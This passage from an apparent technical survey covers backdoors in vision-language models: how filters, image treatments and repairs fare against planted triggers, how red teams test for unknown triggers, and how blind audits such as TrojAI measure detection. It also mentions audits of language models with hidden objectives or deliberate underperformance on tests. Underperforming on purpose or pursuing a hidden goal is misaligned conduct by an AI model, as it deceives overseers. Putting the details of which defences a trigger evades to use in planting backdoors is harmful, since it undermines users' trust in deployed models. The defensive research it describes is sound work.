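An entropy filter works best when the trigger occupies few visual tokens. If attention is spread evenly over 576 tokens, its entropy is log 576, or 6.36. If half of the attention moves to the four tokens under a small square, the entropy drops to 4.56. If that half is instead spread over 144 tokens, a quarter of the image, the entropy is 6.21, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

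BYE has a milder version of this problem. When Rong and colleagues spread several squares over each poisoned image, the share of flagged examples that were actually poisoned fell from 98.8 to 78.8 per cent. The filter still caught 88.6 per cent of the poisoned examples, and the ASR after retraining was 1.2 per cent. Their main tests used squares, so they provide little evidence about blended cartoons or faint noise.

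CleanSight can detect distributed triggers because it adds up attention across the whole image. A blended cartoon can raise that total even if no single token stands out. Distributed triggers are still harder to prune. Zhang and colleagues needed a lower threshold for the blended cartoon than for the square, so the method has to remove more of the image.

*TCAP* (2026) also uses attention outside the image. It measures how the first generated token's attention is divided among the system prompt (the fixed instructions before the user's message), the image and the text. It then selects the attention heads that seem to respond to a trigger and combines their votes on each training example. Such a filter could in principle detect a shift in attention towards the image even when the trigger covers the whole image.

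### Cleaning the image before the model receives it

Someone who has only the finished model has no training data to filter. They can examine its weights, as the AI agent in *TrojanMaxxing* did, or alter every incoming image. Zhang and colleagues compared CleanSight with five such image alterations on LLaVA-1.5. The first three numeric columns give the remaining ASR on visual questions, and the last gives the clean score of the model with the pasted-square backdoor.

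| Treatment | Pasted square | Blended cartoon | Warping | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.9 |
| Blurring | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 59.0 |
| Flipping, shrinking and rotating | 82.8% | 97.7% | 92.6% | 56.5 |
| Masking suspicious areas and repainting them (BDMAE) | 88.3% | 100% | 99.2% | 29.3 |
| Adding noise, then removing it with an image generator (SampDetox) | 94.5% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 61.6 |
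| Blurring, then restoring detail with an image generator (ZIP) | 80.5% | 84.8% | 7.0% | 59.4 |
| CleanSight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 62.6 |

ZIP removed the warping, presumably because restoring the image also straightened it. Most treatments worked better on COCO captions, where all but blurring reduced the square trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to between 27 and 41 per cent. In Rong and colleagues' tests, ZIP cut the ASR on Flickr30k captions from 82.8 to 6.6 per cent but roughly halved the clean captioning score.

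The blurring result is weaker evidence against blurring than it seems. According to the supplement, the researchers mixed 70 per cent of a heavily blurred image with 30 per cent of the sharp original, so a high-contrast square remained visible. Blurring worked much better against *FreqDoor*'s frequency trigger on LLaVA, while JPEG compression left that trigger working more than half the time. Neither treatment is reliable against an unknown trigger, and image-scaling defences work only against triggers that resizing reveals.

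Altering an image can even activate a backdoor. For one model trained with sample-specific noise, the Flickr8k captioning score fell from 131.5 to 72.4 when clean pictures were flipped, shrunk and rotated. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often gave the planted response to the altered pictures, although they contained no trigger.

### Repairing the model

Clean fine-tuning is the simplest repair, because the defender only has to continue training on trusted examples. It often weakens a backdoor without removing it, and it had almost no effect on BadVision. Zhang and colleagues argue that retraining is also expensive and can harm performance on the task the model was adapted for. Their main comparison doesn't include clean fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly measure that trade-off.

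In distillation, the suspect model learns to imitate a more trusted one. If a VLM was fine-tuned from a public model, that public model is the obvious teacher, though it may lack the skills that fine-tuning added. In the VLOOD experiments, matching the original model's outputs during poisoned training was enough by itself to stop the backdoor from forming. This supports distillation only indirectly, since removing an established backdoor may be harder.

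Neuron pruning deletes units that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that they detect the trigger. *ProjLens* found that units in LLaVA-1.5's projector were about equally active on clean and triggered images, so this assumption may not hold there. Removing directions from the weights, by orthogonalisation or low-rank repair, suits such a backdoor better, but it can damage the model's ability to recognise the target class.

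Quantisation takes little compute and sometimes removes a backdoor by accident, but its effects in *TrojanMaxxing* were too unpredictable to rely on. A defender would have to test the quantised model with the trigger to know whether the backdoor was gone.

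## How do red teams test a model for a trigger they do not know?

Red teams, which test a system by attacking it, can rarely find an unknown trigger by showing the model random patterns, because there are too many to try. They have a better chance if they can read the model's weights and use a program to search for patterns that change its answers. To estimate how often such a search succeeds, they can practise on models in which someone else has planted backdoors. Measuring the effect of a known trigger is much simpler, and teams also need to do this for any suspicious pattern the search finds.

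### Measuring a known trigger

An attack success rate (ASR) describes one set of conditions. When Yang and colleagues tested their repair method, for example, their BadNets trigger was always a 30-by-30-pixel patch of noise in the upper-left corner. That is enough to compare repair methods, but it can't show whether a smaller patch in the middle of a compressed photograph would still work. A test matrix varies such conditions systematically:

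| Factor | Example settings | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the image's width | Small squares often work less well |
| Position | Corner, centre, random | The ViT grid may divide the pattern differently |
| Contrast | 8, 32 and 255 brightness levels | A backdoor may ignore a fainter version of its trigger |
| Original resolution | 336, 1008 and 2016 pixels | Shrinking can weaken the pattern |
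| Resampling method | Nearest-neighbour, OpenCV bilinear, Pillow bicubic | Each method gives weight to different pixels |
| JPEG quality | Uncompressed, 90, 60 | Compression removes fine detail |
| Aspect ratio | Square, 4:3, tall and narrow | Stretching, padding or cropping may alter the trigger |
| Prompt | Caption request, question about the scene, question about text | A backdoor may respond only to some requests |
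| Numerical precision | 16, 8 and 4 bits | Quantisation sometimes disables a backdoor |

Testing every combination of nine factors with three settings each would take 3⁹ = 19,683 conditions and, at 300 images per condition, almost 6 million answers from the model. Changing one factor at a time from a single baseline takes 19 conditions and 5,700 answers. However, this misses effects that depend on two factors together, such as a trigger that disappears only when the photograph is large and the software uses nearest-neighbour scaling. An orthogonal array, a standard statistical design, covers every pair of settings in 27 conditions, or 8,100 answers.

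In each condition, the team should show the model three versions of the same images: clean, with the trigger, and with a random pattern of the same size, position and contrast. If the random pattern works as well as the trigger, the model may be reacting to any disturbance there. Running all three versions through a comparable clean model shows how much of the effect is specific to the suspect model.

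Testing clean images matters because a backdoor can activate without its trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, a LLaVA-1.5 model called cars bananas in 25.1 per cent of cases with striped triggers and in 10.1 per cent of cases without them. The baseline for clean utility should be a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison.

Every rate also needs an interval. If the planted response appears for a share *p̂* of *n* images, the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

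$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval is 88.8 to 97.8 per cent for 95 successes in 100 trials, and 93.5 to 96.2 per cent for 950 in 1,000. With only 100 images per condition, a fall from 95 to 90 per cent could easily be due to chance.

### What no activations in 300 trials can show

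Suppose a trigger never produces the planted response in *n* trials. If its true success rate were *p*, the probability of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

After 300 trials without an activation, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. For *n* trials without an activation, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials, and 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000.

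The calculation assumes independent trials. If the tester asks ten questions about each of 30 photographs, the 300 answers may contain little more information than 30 independent ones, for which the limit is 9.5 per cent. The limit also rises when the tester makes a joint claim about many conditions. If all 19 conditions in the smaller plan produce no activations in 300 trials each, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that all 19 activation rates are below about 2 per cent.

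The limit applies only to the tested trigger and conditions. If the tester used square photographs and one prompt, the limit provides no guarantee for tall receipts or other prompts. If the tester instead shows the model 300 *different* random patterns and none activates a backdoor, probably fewer than 1 per cent of such patterns would. That test would almost always miss a backdoor that responds to one exact pattern.

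### Why random trials fail

Even a tiny trigger has an enormous number of possible forms. Each of the 25 pixels in a 5-by-5 black-and-white pattern has two possible values, and the pattern fits into a 336-pixel image at 332 positions in each direction:

$$2^{25} \times (336 - 5 + 1)^2 = 33{,}554{,}432 \times 110{,}224 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{12}$$

Testing all of the roughly 3.7 trillion combinations would take about 117 years at 1,000 answers per second. If only one combination activates the backdoor, a million random trials have about a one in 3.7 million chance of including it.

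Real backdoors usually tolerate some variation in the trigger, which makes them easier to find. If the pattern works at any position, a million random trials have a 3 per cent chance of including it. If the backdoor also tolerates up to three wrong pixels, 2,626 patterns activate it, or about one in every 12,800 possible patterns. The tester would then need about 38,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of success, which is feasible.

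But this example is unusually easy, because the tester knows that the trigger is a 5-by-5 black-and-white square. With ordinary 24-bit colour, a square of that size has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 181 digits. A real tester also doesn't know the trigger's size or whether it is a square.

Whether a trigger works can also depend on the image it is placed on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes test models from a US research programme on backdoors. Some triggers in these models worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour, so a random trial could include the right pattern and still have no effect. Some VLM backdoors also need a particular word in the prompt.

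The tester also has to recognise the planted response. A refusal is easy to spot, but a fluent description of the wrong scene may look like an ordinary error. To catch such cases, the tester can run the model on each image with and without the pattern and have a program flag large differences between the answers.

Testers can improve their odds by trying likely triggers instead of random ones. Attackers have used sticky notes, glasses, cartoons and plain coloured squares, so a list of common objects, logos and photo filters is a sensible start. If testers find nothing with such a list, they have learned little about triggers that aren't on it.

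### What access to the model adds

A pattern that partly matches the trigger might raise the probability of the planted answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. The model still gives its normal answer, so a tester needs to see the probabilities to know that the pattern is worth refining.

A red team that has the model's weights can calculate how the probability of a suspected response would change if each colour value in the image changed slightly. For a 336-pixel-square colour image, one calculation gives 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 of these rates of change, or slopes. Trigger inversion uses the slopes to search for a pattern that produces the response, adjusting the whole pattern at once. The method has trouble if the backdoor responds only to a nearly perfect trigger, because slopes calculated far from that trigger may not show how to get closer to it.

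A search may also find an input that produces the same answer but is not the real trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition on language models, teams received the planted texts and had to reconstruct the triggers. In the best run reported in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the inputs produced the planted text 98.7 per cent of the time but scored 0.167 for matching the real triggers. Sentences chosen at random scored 0.14, and three baseline methods scored lower than that.

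*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), another account of the competition, also stresses how hard it was to tell intended triggers from unintended ones. The teams knew that the model had a backdoor and what the backdoor would make it write, but an auditor may know neither.

A clean version of the model helps red teams find a trigger they do not know. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on an image classifier with 16 planted backdoors, four of which had secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, and both compared the suspect classifier with a clean one. One of the two measured which words, translated into image features, affected the suspect classifier more than the clean one.

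Those triggers worked on only 18 to 40 per cent of images, so a tester can find a backdoor even if it is unreliable. But the entrants seem to have known the target label for each secret trigger, which gave them an advantage.

Triggers that change the style of the whole picture were much harder to identify. For one entry, Reese and colleagues report how well people could pick the trigger from eight options using the program's reconstruction. People chose correctly 59 per cent of the time on average for the four patch triggers, but only 12.5 per cent of the time for the four style triggers, the same rate as guessing.

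### The TrojAI programme

The largest blind tests of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a programme the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020. Its test teams built 19,264 models for competitive rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test models secret. Research teams sent their detectors to NIST as software packages, and NIST ran them on the models without an internet connection.

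Teams could still tune their detectors to the secret test, because they could resubmit about every 12 hours and see the new score. NIST therefore kept another set of models in reserve to check for this. The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge took a similar precaution. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* page, teams could make five trial submissions a day, but those scores did not decide the final ranking.

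Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach. The next table gives the best result that any of three research teams got with it in each image round. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Round | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
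|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can catch far fewer than 92 per cent of backdoored models, depending on its false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 63 per cent of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and about 37 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

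In the first four image-classification rounds, the teams could also learn what a backdoor looks like from at least 1,000 labelled example models. Someone auditing one new VLM has nothing comparable. Later rounds supplied fewer examples, in some cases only one clean model and one backdoored one.

The programme's other main approach looks for unusual statistics in the weights. It is faster than trigger inversion but became much less effective on large models. It works best when the auditor has reference models. A model fine-tuned from a known original is easier to check because the auditor can compare its weights with the original's.

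False alarms were a problem throughout. Some clean models made systematic mistakes that looked like planted responses, and adversarial patterns could cause the same confusion. Other clean models had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". They are worth fixing, but it is a mistake for an audit team to report one as sabotage.

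Detectors that did well in one round often needed a lot of work before they could be used on another kind of model. They were also sensitive to the learning rate and other training settings. NIST warns on its leaderboard that scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not measure a detector's general quality.

Detectors gave mixed results on backdoors with a low attack success rate. On models that answer questions about a text, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors were less reliable. But four detectors that had ranked every model correctly in a later language-model round gave widely varying results on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models is a very small test, but the result is a reason to include weak backdoors in a red-team exercise.

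TrojAI had no round on VLMs. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) lists five major competitions or series on backdoors between 2020 and 2025, and none covered VLMs. The most recent, which attracted 217 teams, used models that forecast spacecraft measurements.

### Measuring an audit team's detection rate

A blind exercise can measure how well an audit team performs with its tools and time limit. An organiser gives the team a mix of backdoored and clean models in random order, without saying how many are backdoored. The clean models should have gone through similar fine-tuning, or the team could identify the backdoored ones just by detecting fine-tuning. The team judges every model before learning any of the answers.

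Even a test on 40 models gives only a rough estimate of a red team's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose 20 of the models are backdoored and 20 are clean, and the team flags 16 of the backdoored models and two of the clean ones. Its detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 92 per cent. Its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, with an interval of 3 to 30 per cent.

If 1 per cent of the models in a later audit have a backdoor, then at these rates a verdict of "no backdoor" lowers the probability that a given model has one to about 0.2 per cent. A verdict of "backdoor" raises it only to about 7.5 per cent, so the team should investigate further before it accuses anyone. The calculation assumes that real backdoors are as easy to find as the practice ones, which is doubtful if the organiser used only simple squares.

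Estimates of detection rates often rest on few trials, as exercises with language models show. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered a language model's hidden objective. That is a detection rate of 75 per cent, but with only four teams the confidence interval is roughly 30 to 95 per cent, and the exercise covered only one model.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. The researchers say they can't estimate a detection rate from so few models and a single team. According to *AuditBench*, the models' answers alone were not enough to identify the underperforming ones.

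Several methods in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were which. The researchers don't count this as evidence that the methods would have worked in the blind exercise. A team that has seen the answers can't repeat a blind exercise on the same models, so an organiser should keep some models in reserve. Automated auditors avoid this problem if they retain nothing between runs, which makes large exercises more practical.

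The closest example for image triggers in VLMs is the small November 2026 test described earlier, in which an AI agent flagged every backdoored model from the weights alone. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another check on a whole VLM in *EntropyScan*. It looks for unusual attention patterns on ordinary images and needs no trigger. They call deciding whether a given model has a backdoor "critical but unexplored".

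No published independent audit appears to have searched a deployed frontier VLM for an unknown image trigger. Developers may have run such tests themselves, and some may describe them in their models' system cards. Outside auditors would find the task difficult because companies usually provide only answers from their most capable models, which rules out methods that need a model's weights or attention values.

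### Testing the model that users will receive

A test result applies to the complete system tested, including the weights, image-processing software, system prompt and numerical precision. For example, a team that tested only a 4-bit copy could miss a backdoor that works at the original precision.

Visual-token pruning saves computation by dropping some of the visual tokens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* that it can also change whether a backdoor activates. Operators can turn pruning on without changing the weights, so an auditor can't tell from the model file alone whether the deployed model will use it. The audit team should ask for the exact serving configuration and run its main tests with that configuration.

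Many services pick each word at random from several likely ones, so the same image can produce different answers. If a trigger works in 20 per cent of answers, collecting ten independent answers per image instead of one raises the chance of seeing it work at least once from 20 to 89 per cent. The team should use the service's sampling settings and report how many answers it collected for each image.

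If the team searches using the model's weights, it may need a different set-up from the one users get, for example because the search software needs higher precision. The team should then retest every suspicious pattern through the complete service, starting with a full-size image file. Retesting can't replace a search under serving conditions, because the first search can miss a backdoor that is active only in the served set-up. If the operator later changes the precision, the resizing library or the pruning, the team has to repeat the relevant tests.
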